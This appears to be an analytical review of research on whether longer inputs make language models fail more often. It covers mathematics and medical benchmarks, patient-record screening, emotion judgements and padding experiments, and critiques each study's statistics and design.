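Rejecting the problems that a screening model solves tends to weaken the correlation between length and failure. Suppose there are 400 candidate problems, and extra length adds 20 percentage points to the chance of failure for both simple and complex problems. The screening model tries each problem once, the team keeps the ones it fails, and a second model with the same chances of failure then tries those.

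| Kind of problem | Candidates | Chance of failure | Kept | Failures by the second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, simple | 100 | 10% | 10 | 1 |
| Short, complex | 100 | 70% | 70 | 49 |
| Long, simple | 100 | 30% | 30 | 9 |
| Long, complex | 100 | 90% | 90 | 81 |

Among all candidates, the failure rate is 40% for short problems and 60% for long ones. Among the problems kept, it is 62.5% for short ones (50 of 80) and 75% for long ones (90 of 120). The screening narrows the gap from 20 points to 12.5 because it removes most of the short problems that aren't complex. Length still matters as much as before.

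Revision could have the opposite effect. A problem writer whose problem is too easy may add a condition or another stage, which makes it both longer and harder. Length would then correlate with failure even if the models had no trouble with long text. The paper doesn't report how many problems the writers revised or how they changed them, so it is unclear which effect was larger.

Selection can also affect the comparison between models. Li (2026), in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, proves that a screening model can't gain from its own part in the selection if the same answers are used to select and to score. In simulated screenings of the programming benchmark BigCodeBench, being one of eight screening models lowered a model's score by 4.07 percentage points, and being one of 96 lowered it by 0.39. When four of the eight screening models came from one line, other models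 in that line also lost 0.66 points relative to similar models from elsewhere.

Cabrera and colleagues tested five models, which include close relatives of both screening models but not the screening models themselves. Screening with two models may well have a larger effect than screening with eight. Still, GPT 5 had the lowest failure rate, 26 points below the next model's, even though it is related to the screening model GPT 5.2, so selection is unlikely to explain the main differences between the models.

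### Whether the models share a slope

Problem length wouldn't affect the gaps between models if they all had the same length slope. Cabrera and colleagues estimate the variance of the slopes at 0.006, which they call very small, and they describe the fitted lines as nearly parallel.

The variance of 0.006 is in squared units, so the standard deviation, about 0.08, is the better figure to compare with the average slope of 0.118. By that comparison, the slopes vary a lot between models. Doubling the length of the text would be associated with a failure rate about 14 percentage points higher for a model one standard deviation above the average slope, but only 3 points higher for a model one standard deviation below it. These estimates don't support the claim that models degrade at comparable rates. The slopes for solution length vary somewhat less, with a standard deviation of 0.055 around an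 average of 0.137.

The slope variance looks small partly because it appears beside an intercept variance of 0.281. The intercept is the predicted failure on a problem with no words, which is far outside the data, so we can infer little about ordinary problems from its standard deviation of 0.53. The five models' actual failure rates have a standard deviation of only 0.16.

The regression also gives a covariance of −0.042 between intercepts and slopes. Dividing by the two standard deviations gives

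−0.042/√(0.281 × 0.006) = −1.02.

A correlation can't be below −1, so the reported value must be off because of rounding, and the true estimate is close to −1. The fitted lines therefore start far apart and converge at roughly 1,000 words. Models that fail more often overall have flatter slopes.

A ceiling on failure could produce this pattern. GPT 4.1 fails 86% of the time, so its failure rate can rise by at most 14 points, while GPT 5's can rise by 58. Only 90 of the 607 problems had a mean failure of exactly 0 or 1, so the ceiling is not absolute. But if extra length multiplied the odds of failure by the same factor for every model, each model's slope would be roughly proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is its failure rate. GPT 5's slope would then be about twice GPT 4.1's, and the slopes of the five models would have a standard deviation of about 0.03. A ceiling could therefore explain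 the direction of the pattern, but probably not all of the reported spread.

The estimate may also be unreliable. *Parsimonious Mixed Models* (2015), a paper on regressions of this kind, treats very large correlations between such terms as a sign that the regression has more parameters than the data can support. It recommends setting the correlations to zero at first. The regression here estimates two variances and a covariance from only five models. The slopes could be similar or quite different. If they differ in the way the regression suggests, the gaps between strong and weak models are smaller on longer problems.

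### Disagreement between models

Cabrera and colleagues also examined whether longer problems distinguish less well between models. They measured disagreement on a problem by the variance of the five models' failure fractions, but the mean failure μ limits how large this variance can be.

A number between 0 and 1 is never smaller than its square, so the average of the squared failure fractions is at most their mean, μ. The variance is that average minus μ², so it can't exceed μ − μ², or μ(1 − μ). This limit is 0.25 when μ is 0.5, but only 0.09 when μ is 0.9. On a benchmark where most problems have a mean failure above one half, anything that correlates with more failure will therefore tend to correlate with less disagreement, because the maximum variance falls as μ rises above 0.5.

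To allow for this, they divided each variance by its limit. They left out the 90 problems on which all 25 attempts had the same result, because the limit there is zero. On the remaining 517, the adjusted disagreement correlated at −0.21 with statement length and −0.17 with solution length.

The division doesn't fully solve the problem. Suppose the models fail 20 of their 25 attempts at a problem. Four models could fail every time while the fifth always succeeds, which would give the maximum adjusted score of 1. If they fail 24 of 25, one model must have succeeded once, and the adjusted score is always 0.17. The hardest problems therefore still have low scores for arithmetical reasons. Cabrera and colleagues mention that such effects remain and treat this analysis as exploratory. They suggest at most that longer problems may separate models a little less well in this benchmark.

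### A better regression and its limits

Cabrera and colleagues describe their associations as "descriptive rather than causal", but they call statement length a potential driver of failure that deserves further experiments. Their regression has terms for each model but none for each problem, so it treats five results on the same problem as independent after accounting for length. It also fits a straight line to an outcome that can take only six values between 0 and 1.

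They propose a hierarchical binomial model of the number of failures, with effects for both models and problems. One version would be

*k*ᵢₘ ~ Binomial(5, *p*ᵢₘ), with ln(*p*ᵢₘ/(1 − *p*ᵢₘ)) = α + β*L*ᵢ + *u*ₘ + *v*ₘ*L*ᵢ + *w*ᵢ,

where *k*ᵢₘ is the number of failures in five attempts and *w*ᵢ is the difficulty of problem *i* beyond what its length predicts. This would handle both the ceiling and the shared difficulty of each problem. It still wouldn't separate length from content, because it assumes that *w*ᵢ is unrelated to length. If harder problems tend to have longer statements, β will include part of their difficulty.

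Length is easier to separate from difficulty for answers than for inputs. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) collected 16 chains of reasoning for each question and compared longer and shorter ones on the same question, which removes the question's difficulty from the comparison. An ordinary benchmark doesn't allow this for input length, since every attempt at a problem starts from the same text. Separating the two requires an experiment that rewrites the same problem at different lengths.

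### Evidence from public benchmarks

Studies of public mathematics benchmarks mostly find a relation in the same direction, though they used older models and don't closely repeat the design. Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Solve Longer Math Word Problems Better?*, ran GPT-3.5 on GSM8K and found that the problems it failed had significantly more tokens than those it solved. To check whether the longer problems were also harder, they counted the steps GPT-3.5 took and tested whether length rose with the number of steps. The result was not significant (p = 0.15), so they concluded that difficulty was not a confounder. That conclusion is too strong, because a non-significant test doesn't show that there is no relation, and the number of steps a model writes is a weak measure of difficulty, especially when it gets the problem wrong. Xu and colleagues then lengthened the same problems,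 which is a much better test of the effect of length.

Srivatsa and Kochmar (2024), in *What Makes Math Word Problems Challenging for LLMs?*, tried to hold the mathematics constant by sorting 7,473 GSM8K questions into 100 groups with similar numbers, operations and other mathematical features. In one group of 62 questions, the Spearman correlation between word count and success was −0.43. This is stronger than the correlation for the 607 expert-written problems, but the paper lists only the "notable" results out of 900 correlations (100 groups times nine features of the wording). About one of the 900 would be significant at the 0.1% level by chance. The average correlation across all groups would be more informative.

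MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, sorts its problems into five difficulty levels, so researchers can compare length with a separate measure of difficulty. *CogMath* (2025) divided the MATH problems into five equal groups by length and tested seven models. Performance fell somewhat as length increased, but much less than it fell from one difficulty level to the next. The paper doesn't compare long and short problems within a level, so the decline with length may be due to difficulty.

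Length is also a poor guide to difficulty across benchmarks. According to *Why Search When You Can Transfer?* (2026), problems from the hardest level of MATH average 40 words, while the school problems in GSM8K average 46. A correlation computed across both benchmarks could easily suggest that longer problems are easier.

Patil, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, generated algebra problems with a program, which let them vary length, nesting and the number of steps separately. All seven of their models failed on sums longer than 201 tokens, but they regard length as a stand-in for nesting and long chains of steps. Their length test can't establish this alone, because every extra number in a sum also requires another addition. Two other tests are more informative. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly added 300 copies of the same number by multiplying, so it could handle a very long expression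 when there was a short way to solve it. But no model solved any problem with 12 steps that each depended on the one before, although such an expression contains only about 25 numbers and operators.

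## Medical questions, patient records and personal accounts: no correlation, or the opposite one

Longer texts do not always go with worse answers, although Cabrera and colleagues found that models failed more often on longer mathematics problems. In one test, ChatGPT did about equally well on long and short medical examination questions. In a Dutch hospital, the patient records that a model judged correctly were slightly longer than those it judged incorrectly, under one set of instructions. GPT-4 judged people's emotional experiences more accurately from longer descriptions.

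### Practice questions for the US medical licensing examination

*In-depth analysis of ChatGPT's performance based on specific signaling words and phrases* (Knoedler, Knoedler and colleagues, 2024) used practice questions from Amboss, a commercial question bank for medical students. The questions imitate Step 1 of the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE), and each has one correct option. In June 2023 the team typed the 2,377 questions that had no images into ChatGPT 3.5, starting a new chat for each. ChatGPT answered 2,351 and got 1,312 of those right (55.8%).

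The questions averaged 762 characters, or about 106 words. Spearman's correlation between length and correctness was −0.010 for characters (p = 0.63) and 0.024 for words (p = 0.24). Neither result is significant, but the large number of questions makes the 95% confidence intervals narrow, from about −0.05 to 0.03 for characters and from −0.02 to 0.06 for words. Both intervals exclude anything close to −0.28, the equivalent correlation in the mathematics study.

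The intervals constrain the length slope less tightly, because the questions are fairly uniform in length. If their lengths are roughly lognormal, a correlation of −0.05 with characters corresponds to a fall in accuracy of about 6 percentage points per doubling in length, close to the 8 points in the mathematics study. The word counts vary more and give a tighter limit, with an interval that allows a fall of at most about 2 points per doubling or a rise of up to 7.

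### Human results on the same questions

Amboss records how many of its users answer each question correctly, and Knoedler and colleagues used this data to sort the questions into five difficulty levels. ChatGPT did worse on questions that people found harder, with a Spearman correlation of −0.306 between difficulty and accuracy. Longer questions were slightly easier for people. Difficulty correlated with length at −0.089 in characters and −0.131 in words.

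Easier content could therefore have hidden a harmful effect of length on ChatGPT's accuracy. If length were related to accuracy only through human difficulty, we would expect a correlation of −0.131 × −0.306 = 0.040 for words, and 0.027 for characters. The actual correlations, 0.024 and −0.010, are a little lower. Holding human difficulty constant gives partial correlations of about −0.02 for words and −0.04 for characters. Neither is significant at the 5% level, so any hidden effect is probably small.

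This check is limited because human difficulty accounts for only about 9% of the variance in ChatGPT's results (0.306 squared), so questions that are equally hard for people can differ a lot in difficulty for a model. Long questions may also tire readers, in which case the human results already include part of the effect of length, and holding them constant removes that part.

Comparing scores within difficulty levels can mislead too. Users outscored ChatGPT on the easiest questions, 87.0% to 79.9%, but scored lower on the hardest, 16.3% to 25.9%. Knoedler and colleagues suggest that hard questions may trigger human biases that don't affect ChatGPT. A simpler explanation is the way the questions were sorted. A question counts as very hard because users did badly on it, so any test taker whose mistakes only partly overlap with theirs will tend to look better than users at that level and worse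 at the easiest one.

A regression can include both length and how hard the questions are for people, but it needs many questions. *Factors Associated With the Accuracy of Large Language Models* (2025) does this for 282 questions on basic medical science. For GPT-4, each extra word multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 1.00, with a 95% interval from 0.98 to 1.02. For 50 extra words, the interval is 0.36 to 2.7, so the result is compatible with a large effect in either direction.

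### Other examinations and later models

Studies of other medical examinations mostly found weak negative correlations. *Analyzing Question Characteristics Influencing ChatGPT’s Performance in 3000 USMLE®-Style Questions*, which covers Step 2 of the examination, reports a correlation of −0.076. The large number of questions makes this highly significant, but length accounts for only about 0.6% of the variance, the same share as word count in MMLU. For Step 3, *Pure Wisdom or Potemkin Villages?* reports −0.069 for ChatGPT 3.5 and no significant correlation for ChatGPT 4. *Sailing the Seven Seas*, a 2023 comparison of six national examinations, reports significant correlations for Italy (−0.178) and France (−0.115). With 300 questions per country, it could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.16 or stronger.

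Models from 2024 may still do worse on longer questions. Bean, Korgul and colleagues (2023), in *Do Large Language Models have Shared Weaknesses in Medical Question Answering?*, collected 874 questions from Polish licensing examinations, and a revised version covers models from 2024. For each model, they fitted a logistic regression of correctness on the logarithm of the word count. The slope was −0.71 for Microsoft's small model Phi 3 Medium and −0.28 for GPT-4o. Starting from each model's overall accuracy, doubling the length of a question would lower the score by about 12 percentage points for Phi 3 and 3 points for GPT-4o. All seven main models had negative slopes, but those for GPT-4o and Claude Opus were not significant.

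Hoch, Funk and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing advanced large language models in otolaryngology board examinations*, also found small negative correlations between question length and score, from −0.043 to −0.152, for ten models on 2,576 German questions about ear, nose and throat medicine. Question format may explain part of these correlations if questions that can have several correct options tend to be longer, since GPT-4o scored 31.9% on those and 61.0% on questions with one correct option.

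Evidence for 2025 models is thin because they make few mistakes. In *Performance of DeepSeek-R1, ChatGPT (GPT-o3-mini), and Gemini 2.0 Flash*, Meyer, Karay and colleagues (2025) gave three models 200 German questions on which medical students average 35%. DeepSeek-R1 got 96% right. The eight questions it got wrong had a median length of 70 words, compared with 54 for the rest (p = 0.049). The difference was similar for o3-mini (p = 0.04) and not significant for Gemini. None of the differences remained significant after correction for multiple tests. Meyer and colleagues call long questions a persistent challenge for language models, but 8 to 15 errors per model are too few to establish this.

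The effect could also be large. Converting DeepSeek's p-value to a rank-biserial correlation gives about −0.41. If each question DeepSeek failed were paired with each one it answered correctly, the failed question would be longer in roughly 70% of pairs.

Later models have made this problem worse because they fail so few questions. *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models* (2026) reports that four models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each scored above 95% on the Japanese national examination. GPT-5.2 Thinking scored 97.2% on internal medicine questions in *Comparative Error Analysis of GPT-5.2 Reasoning Modes* (2026). At that pass rate, a study would need about 1,160 questions to detect a difference of half a standard deviation in length between passed and failed questions.

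The closest repeat of the 2023 result comes from a harder test. In *Cross-Lingual Empirical Evaluation of Large Language Models for Arabic Medical Tasks*, Abouzahir, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave models Arabic examination questions and English machine translations of them. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored about 62% in both languages, so there were plenty of errors to study. Its accuracy stayed fairly stable as the English questions got longer, but fell with length in Arabic. Med42-70B, a medical model, showed the same pattern.

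Each pair of questions has the same medical content, so content alone can't explain why only the Arabic results fell. Arabic text also needs more tokens, about 2.4 per word against 1.5 or 1.6 for English. Content may still contribute, because the gap between the languages was wider on questions for later years of study, and those may be longer. The researchers show the trends as curves and give no correlations, so the size of these trends is hard to compare with the earlier results.

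### Evidence and load

Extra text can help a model by supplying evidence, and it can hurt by giving the model more to search through and more chances to be misled. A simple way to write the net effect of one added word on the expected score is

*eg* − *c*,

where *e* is the share of added words that bear on the answer, *g* is the average gain from such a word and *c* is the cost of handling one more word of any kind. If most of the added words are useful, the score rises with length. If few are, it falls. *g* also shrinks once the text contains what the model needs, so the score can rise at first and then fall.

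Models seem to answer users' health questions best when the questions are of intermediate length. *Dr. GPT Will See You Now, but Should It?* (2025) reports the best validity ratings for answers to questions of 60 to 250 characters. It attributes the lower ratings for very short questions to missing clinical detail.

Guidelines for the USMLE, the US medical licensing examination, tell question writers to leave out unnecessary material and information designed to mislead, according to *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (Xiong, Walker and Jiang, 2026). A long question should therefore be long mainly because it describes more of the patient's condition. This may be why length has so little relation to difficulty, even for people. When Xiong and colleagues predicted human difficulty from question length, option length and a few other simple features, the predictions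 correlated with actual difficulty at 0.23 for USMLE questions and 0.10 for questions from an examination for physician assistants.

*What Makes Medical Examination Items Difficult?* (2026) puts more weight on how much work remains after the reader recognises the clinical problem. A question may describe a disease at length and ask only for its name, or describe it briefly and ask how the standard drug for it works.

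### Screening patient records for HIV testing

Hospital records have no such guidelines, and much of their content is irrelevant to any one decision. *Automated HIV Screening on Dutch Electronic Health Records with Large Language Models* (Zhou, Jhingoer and colleagues, 2025) tested MedGemma, Google's medical language model, on the records of 1,063 patients in Rotterdam. The model had to decide whether each patient should have an HIV test. The answer was yes if the record showed at least one of 36 indicator conditions, such as hepatitis B or unexplained weight loss, and no valid reason for exclusion.

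Zhou and colleagues wrote two prompts, both listing the conditions and their exclusions. The simple one asked the model to find any indicator condition, check the exclusions and decide. The complex one set out nine steps and added rules for reading virology results, lists of drugs and diseases that suppress the immune system and might explain a condition without HIV, exceptions to those rules, and a check for earlier HIV tests. So a prescription or an old test result deep in the record could matter more under the complex prompt.

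The researchers removed records of extreme length and used a Mann-Whitney test to compare the token counts of correct and incorrect cases. They found no significant difference under the simple prompt (p = 0.174), but under the complex prompt the correct cases had longer inputs (p = 0.003). They suggest that the detailed instructions helped the model use the extra context in longer records.

The p-values make the evidence for this look stronger than it is. The first test was two-sided and the second one-sided; a two-sided version of the second would give a p-value of about 0.006. That is still significant, but it corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.08. The simple prompt's result corresponds to a correlation of about 0.04, either positive or negative. Nobody tested the difference between the two prompts, and it can't be inferred from one result being significant and the other not.

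The mix of patients offers another explanation. 957 of the 1,063 patients did not need a test, so a program that always answered no would be right 90% of the time. MedGemma, taking the majority of three runs, was right 69% of the time with the simple prompt and 80% with the complex one. The complex prompt mainly made it answer no more often. The share of patients it correctly excluded rose from 67% to 82%, while the share of patients needing a test that it found fell from 89% to 65%. (The published table appears to swap the two exclusion figures between the prompts; the values here follow from the accuracies.)

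If longer records also made the model answer "no" more often, its accuracy would rise with length even if it became no better at identifying which patients needed a test. Answering "yes" for a random 40% of these patients gives 58% accuracy, while answering "yes" for a random 20% gives 74%. Comparing record lengths separately for patients who needed a test and those who didn't would show whether this happened.

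Correct answers were shorter than incorrect ones under the simple prompt, but there was no detectable difference in length under the complex prompt. Longer records tended to get longer answers under both prompts.

### Judging emotions from descriptions of events

*Assessing the Reliability and Validity of GPT-4 in Annotating Emotion Appraisal Ratings* (Ruder, Uusberg and Sirts, 2025) studies appraisals, a person's own evaluations of an event. People had described 1,200 emotional events and rated each from 1 to 5 on 21 appraisals, such as how sudden the event was and whether someone else caused it. GPT-4 and five human readers per text then tried to infer those ratings from the description. The root mean squared error, measured against the writer's ratings, was 1.45 for GPT-4 and 1.57 for the human readers.

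Error fell as descriptions got longer. The Spearman correlation between length in characters and error was −0.79 for GPT-4 and −0.75 for people. These correlations almost certainly describe averages instead of individual texts, which may be why they look far stronger than any in the medical or mathematical studies. Ruder and colleagues sorted the texts into ten bins, each 100 characters wide, and compared the average error in each bin. They report the correlations immediately after this comparison without stating which data they used. They describe the correlations for ratings of pleasantness and unpleasantness as near perfect. On individual texts, almost all descriptions of the same length would need to have the same error, which is hardly believable for guesses about feelings.

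Averaging inflates a correlation because it removes most of the variation between texts of similar length. With *m* texts at each of several evenly spaced lengths, a correlation *r* between individual texts becomes approximately

*r*/√(*r*² + (1 − *r*²)/*m*)

between the averages. If *r* is −0.14 and there are 100 texts at each length, the result is about −0.82. The real bins were also very uneven. About 800 of the 1,200 texts had 100 characters or fewer, yet that bin counts no more in the correlation than one with a handful of long texts. The published values therefore support the direction of the relation, but they don't reveal its strength for individual descriptions.

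The direction makes sense, because a short description often lacks the evidence for a rating. "I lost my job" doesn't show whether the writer expected it or whose fault it was, but a few more sentences might. The error levelled off at around 400 to 500 characters, perhaps because further detail added little evidence.

The human readers' results make this explanation more convincing. Their accuracy improved with length in much the same way as GPT-4's, which suggests that the longer descriptions were easier for any reader to judge. If only GPT-4 had improved, the cause might have been how it handles short inputs, since Ruder and colleagues noticed that it sometimes gave empty or inconsistent responses to them. But the human results can't show that the extra words made the descriptions easier to judge. People who write more may choose clearer events or rate their own feelings more carefully.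 Giving the same readers shortened versions of the long descriptions would separate these possibilities.

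## The same problem with added text: experiments that vary only length

In a padding experiment, researchers take one item, add text that isn't needed to answer it, and compare a model's results on the two versions. The correct answer stays the same, so a consistent change in the pass rate must come from the added text.

### What padding can identify

Suppose a model's expected score on an item is α + β*L* + γ*D*, where *L* is the item's length and *D* its difficulty. Suppose also that difficulty rises by δ, on average, for each added unit of length across the benchmark. An analyst who compares long items with short ones will then measure the slope

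*b* = β + γδ.

The correlation across items depends on the sum β + γδ, so many different values of β and γδ fit the same data. Padding changes *L* but not *D*, so adding it lets us measure β alone.

The comparison is also precise, because each item is its own control. Suppose padding 200 items turns 30 right answers wrong and 10 wrong answers right, which lowers the pass rate from 70% to 60%. A sign test on the 40 changed items gives a p-value of 0.002. If the 70% and 60% came from two separate sets of 200 items, the p-value would be about 0.035.

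Researchers can still create a false length effect if they pad only the items a model has already solved. If the model has an 80% chance of solving each item on any run, its original score on the selected items is 100% because the items it failed were excluded. It will score about 80% on the padded versions even if padding does nothing. Running the short versions a second time would reveal the problem, because the score on those would also fall to about 80%.

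No single design varies length and nothing else. Filler between the evidence and the question increases the distance between them. Filler in front of both keeps them together but moves them later in the input, and filler after both separates them from the answer. The filler's content can also affect the score, since a model may treat part of it as evidence. Researchers therefore need several designs that hold different factors fixed.

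### FLenQA

*Same Task, More Tokens* (Levy, Jacoby and Goldberg, 2024) introduced FLenQA, an early dataset of this kind. It has three simple reasoning tasks with 100 base items each. Every item contains two key paragraphs and a true-or-false question that requires both. For example, one paragraph says that a man is in a certain living room, the other says that the room has a marble floor, and the question is whether the man is in a marble-floored room. The names and facts are invented, so a model can't answer from memory.

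Levy and colleagues expanded each item from about 250 tokens to 500, 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000. Average accuracy across five models, including GPT-4 and Gemini Pro, fell from 92% to 68%. Guessing gives 50%, so the fall is larger when corrected for chance, from 0.84 to 0.36 in Cohen's κ. All five models could accept inputs far longer than 3,000 tokens.

The researchers also varied the position of the key paragraphs and the kind of filler. Most models did better when the two paragraphs were next to each other, and often best when both came at the end. Filler from books usually lowered accuracy more than paragraphs from other items of the same task, although Levy and colleagues had expected the books to be easier to ignore. In one version the filler was only copies of the key paragraphs, so the models had no irrelevant text to search through. Accuracy still fell with length, but much less for GPT-3.5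 and GPT-4.

Some of the lost accuracy came from models not answering in the required form. As inputs grew, some models more often replied that the text lacked the necessary information, which counted as a wrong answer, and some leaned towards "false". Asking for step-by-step reasoning didn't prevent the decline, because for most models it raised accuracy by about the same amount at every length. The written steps also left out key facts more often in longer inputs, and these omissions were associated with wrong answers. The models may therefore have had trouble finding the evidence rather than reasoning about it.

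### Recitation, whitespace and masked filler

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, tried to rule out that explanation. They put each item's evidence first and its question last, with up to 30,000 tokens of filler between them. The items came from MMLU, GSM8K, HumanEval and a simple task in which the model adds up three of 50 listed variables. The GSM8K evidence included worked reasoning steps, so those scores aren't comparable with ordinary GSM8K results.

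In a separate run, they asked each model to copy out the evidence and question word for word, and counted any deviation as a failure. With essays by the programmer Paul Graham as filler, Llama-3.1-8B copied 970 of 1,000 MMLU items exactly at 30,000 tokens, the same share as without filler. Its accuracy on MMLU still fell by 24.2 percentage points, from 63.2% to 39.0%. Guessing gives 25%. At 7,500 tokens, accuracy had already fallen by 21.4 points.

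Recitation didn't always hold up this well. Mistral-7B's exact recitation of MMLU items fell by 28.9 points at 30,000 tokens, so some of its MMLU errors may come from failing to retrieve the item. But on the addition task, Mistral still recited 99% of items exactly while its accuracy fell from 68% to 2%.

A model that can copy a passage on request may still fail to use it while solving a problem. In one published example, a model received the values *x*₁ = 100 and *x*₂ = *x*₁, then 25,000 spaces, then a question that required *x*₂. It correctly wrote that *x*₂ equals 100, but three steps later it wrote that it had no value for *x*₂.

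To reduce distraction, Du and colleagues replaced the essays with whitespace. They then masked the filler so that the model could not attend to it. The model could use only the text in the short version, but the positions of the evidence and question were still 30,000 tokens apart. In a last variant, they put the whitespace before the evidence, so that the evidence stayed next to the question. The table shows the fall in accuracy, in percentage points, at 30,000 tokens of filler.

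| Model and task | Essays between | Whitespace between | Masked filler between | Whitespace in front |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, addition | 85.0 | 48.0 | 50.0 | 20.0 |
| Llama, GSM8K | 12.3 | 7.0 | 19.6 | 7.1 |
| Llama, MMLU | 24.2 | 20.2 | 21.1 | 19.4 |
| Llama, HumanEval | 47.6 | 31.7 | 50.0 | 18.3 |
| Mistral, addition | 66.0 | 28.0 | 34.0 | 17.0 |
| Mistral, GSM8K | 34.2 | 30.0 | 15.1 | 7.9 |
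| Mistral, MMLU | 20.3 | 14.0 | 11.8 | 10.1 |
| Mistral, HumanEval | 34.8 | 11.0 | 7.9 | 9.8 |
| Average | 41 | 24 | 26 | 14 |

On average, essays lowered scores by about 17 points more than whitespace did, which is a rough estimate of the harm from meaningful but irrelevant text. Masked filler lowered scores about as much as whitespace in the same place, so distance between the evidence and the question can hurt a model even when it has no extra text to process. Whitespace in front of both leaves that distance unchanged but still lowered scores by 14 points. The "context length alone" in the paper's title therefore seems to cover at least two effects, one from the distance and one from the additional tokens.

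Small differences in the table mean little, because the team ran each experiment only once. The condition without filler should be nearly the same in all four experiments, yet Mistral's GSM8K score in that condition ranged from 64.2% to 70.6%. Mistral has a stated limit of 32,000 tokens, and the longest inputs were close to that limit. Llama's limit is 128,000 tokens, but its scores fell just as clearly.

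Larger commercial models were much less affected. With 30,000 tokens of whitespace between evidence and question, GPT-4o still solved every addition problem. It lost 7.0 points on GSM8K, 1.0 on MMLU and 3.1 on HumanEval. Gemini 2.0 also kept a perfect score on addition and lost 3.9 points on MMLU, but it gained 6.2 on GSM8K. On HumanEval it lost 11.0 points at 7,500 tokens and only 1.8 at 30,000.

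Some of these changes may be noise. GPT-4o's loss of 3.1 points on HumanEval is a net loss of five problems out of 164. Even if no other results changed, a sign test would give a p-value of 0.06. GPT-4o's loss on GSM8K is more convincing because it was between 7.0 and 8.5 points at all three lengths tested.

Du and colleagues also tested a remedy in which Mistral recited the relevant evidence from a long GSM8K input, then solved the problem in a new, short prompt containing only the recited text. With 26,250 tokens of filler, the remedy raised accuracy from 35.5% to 66.7%. It also raised accuracy from 70.6% to 76.2% with no filler, so shortening the input can't account for all of the gain. It does account for most of it, since accuracy fell by only 9.5 points with the remedy as filler increased from zero to 26,250 tokens, compared with 35.1 points without it.

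### Shorter reasoning as a possible mechanism

Padding can also change how much a model reasons before answering. In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) tested five models on 400 olympiad-level mathematics problems, both alone and after 64,000 tokens of Shakespeare's plays labelled as old data. All five models wrote less reasoning with the plays included.

| Model | Accuracy, problem alone | Accuracy with the plays | Reduction in reasoning tokens |
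|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 73.8% | 64.0% | 51% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.5% | 67.8% | 43% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.7% | 67.0% | 32% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.8% | 70.8% | 21% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 82.8% | 80.3% | 14% |

The models that shortened their reasoning most also lost the most accuracy. Five models provide only weak evidence of a causal link, and Gemini's 2.5-point loss amounts to ten problems.

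Reasoning also got shorter with far fewer than 64,000 added tokens. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, a few hundred added tokens shortened Qwen3.5's reasoning by 18%, and longer filler shortened it by about 50%. Qwen's written reasoning showed no confusion about the task. Models that mentioned the plays usually called them irrelevant and continued with the mathematics.

Most of the missing reasoning was checking. On MATH-500, an older model, Qwen3-32B, reached its first candidate answer after 797 tokens without filler and 698 with it, a reduction of 12%. The text after that answer shrank by 36%. To test whether the filler itself caused this, Rodionov and colleagues took nearly finished chains of reasoning, removed the last 64 tokens and let the model continue from the same text with different amounts of filler in the prompt. The model ended its reasoning within the next 64 tokens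 in 21% of cases with no filler, 26% with 128 tokens of filler and 46% with 16,000.

Less checking should matter most on problems that a model sometimes gets wrong. Rodionov and colleagues ran each of 30 problems 50 times on Gemma 4 and gpt-oss-120b and sorted the problems by accuracy without filler. Padding lowered accuracy mostly on the medium and hard problems. Regression to the mean can't easily explain this, because it would make accuracy appear to fall in the easiest group and rise in the hardest. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) found a related pattern without padding. Reasoning length made little difference on questions that a model nearly always or almost never solved. On questions it solved some of the time, accuracy was lower when the reasoning was much shorter or longer than usual.

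Shorter reasoning probably doesn't explain the whole drop in accuracy, though. When Rodionov and colleagues made the models check their work again and removed the plays, Gemma's accuracy rose from 67.0% to 71.8%, close to the 72.7% it scored on the problems alone. Qwen3.5's rose only from 67.8% to 69.3%, well short of its 74.5% on the problems alone. The team also trained a smaller model, Olmo 3 7B, on examples with irrelevant text. After that training, its reasoning was almost as long with filler as without, but filler still lowered its accuracy on MATH-500 by 2.3 points, compared with 3.1 before.

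Models can also reason much less with almost no loss of accuracy. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, an unrelated exchange earlier in the chat cut Gemini 3 Flash's reasoning by 74%, while its accuracy fell only from 89.6% to 88.7%, so much of the reasoning it skipped was probably unnecessary.

### Chat histories and longer conversations

Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5. The models answered 306 questions about chat histories, once with the full history (about 113,000 tokens) and once with only the relevant parts (about 300 tokens). Every model did better with the short version. The full histories sometimes included passages that only seemed relevant, and the Claude models often declined to answer when given the full history, so distraction and caution contributed to the gap as well as length.

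Chroma sells a database that developers use to find relevant passages and send only those to a model, so it benefits commercially from evidence that long inputs work badly. It released the code for its tests, which lets others check them. It presents most results as charts, so the size of the effect is hard to compare with other studies.

Longer conversations don't always lower accuracy. *Is Length Really A Liability?* (Neergaard, Qiu and Chersoni, 2026) tested models on 999 yes-or-no questions from the BoolQ benchmark and let them answer "I don't know". Each question came either immediately or as the last of 6, 11, 16 or 21 turns. The earlier turns were of four kinds: requests to confirm the rules for answering, questions about related topics, questions about made-up terms, and prompts that nudged the model towards the wrong answer.

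Testing three small open models gave 12 combinations of model and conversation. The odds of a correct rather than an incorrect answer rose significantly with the number of turns in eight combinations and showed no significant trend in three. The odds fell only for Qwen2.5 with the misleading turns, where the model also output "I don't know" less often as the conversation grew.

These conversations weren't neutral filler, because the turns about rules gave the model useful advice, not to guess and to rely on widely accepted facts, and the turns about related topics may have brought up relevant knowledge. The odds also leave out "I don't know" answers. One model, Phi-4-mini, gave more of these as every kind of conversation grew longer, so its odds could improve even if its share of correct answers didn't. The study by Neergaard and colleagues is therefore better evidence about the content of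 earlier turns than about length.

### Evidence from newer models

Padding still lowered the scores of models from early 2026, such as Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4, but by less than it did for the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models in the 2025 study. The tasks differ, so the comparison is only a rough measure of progress.

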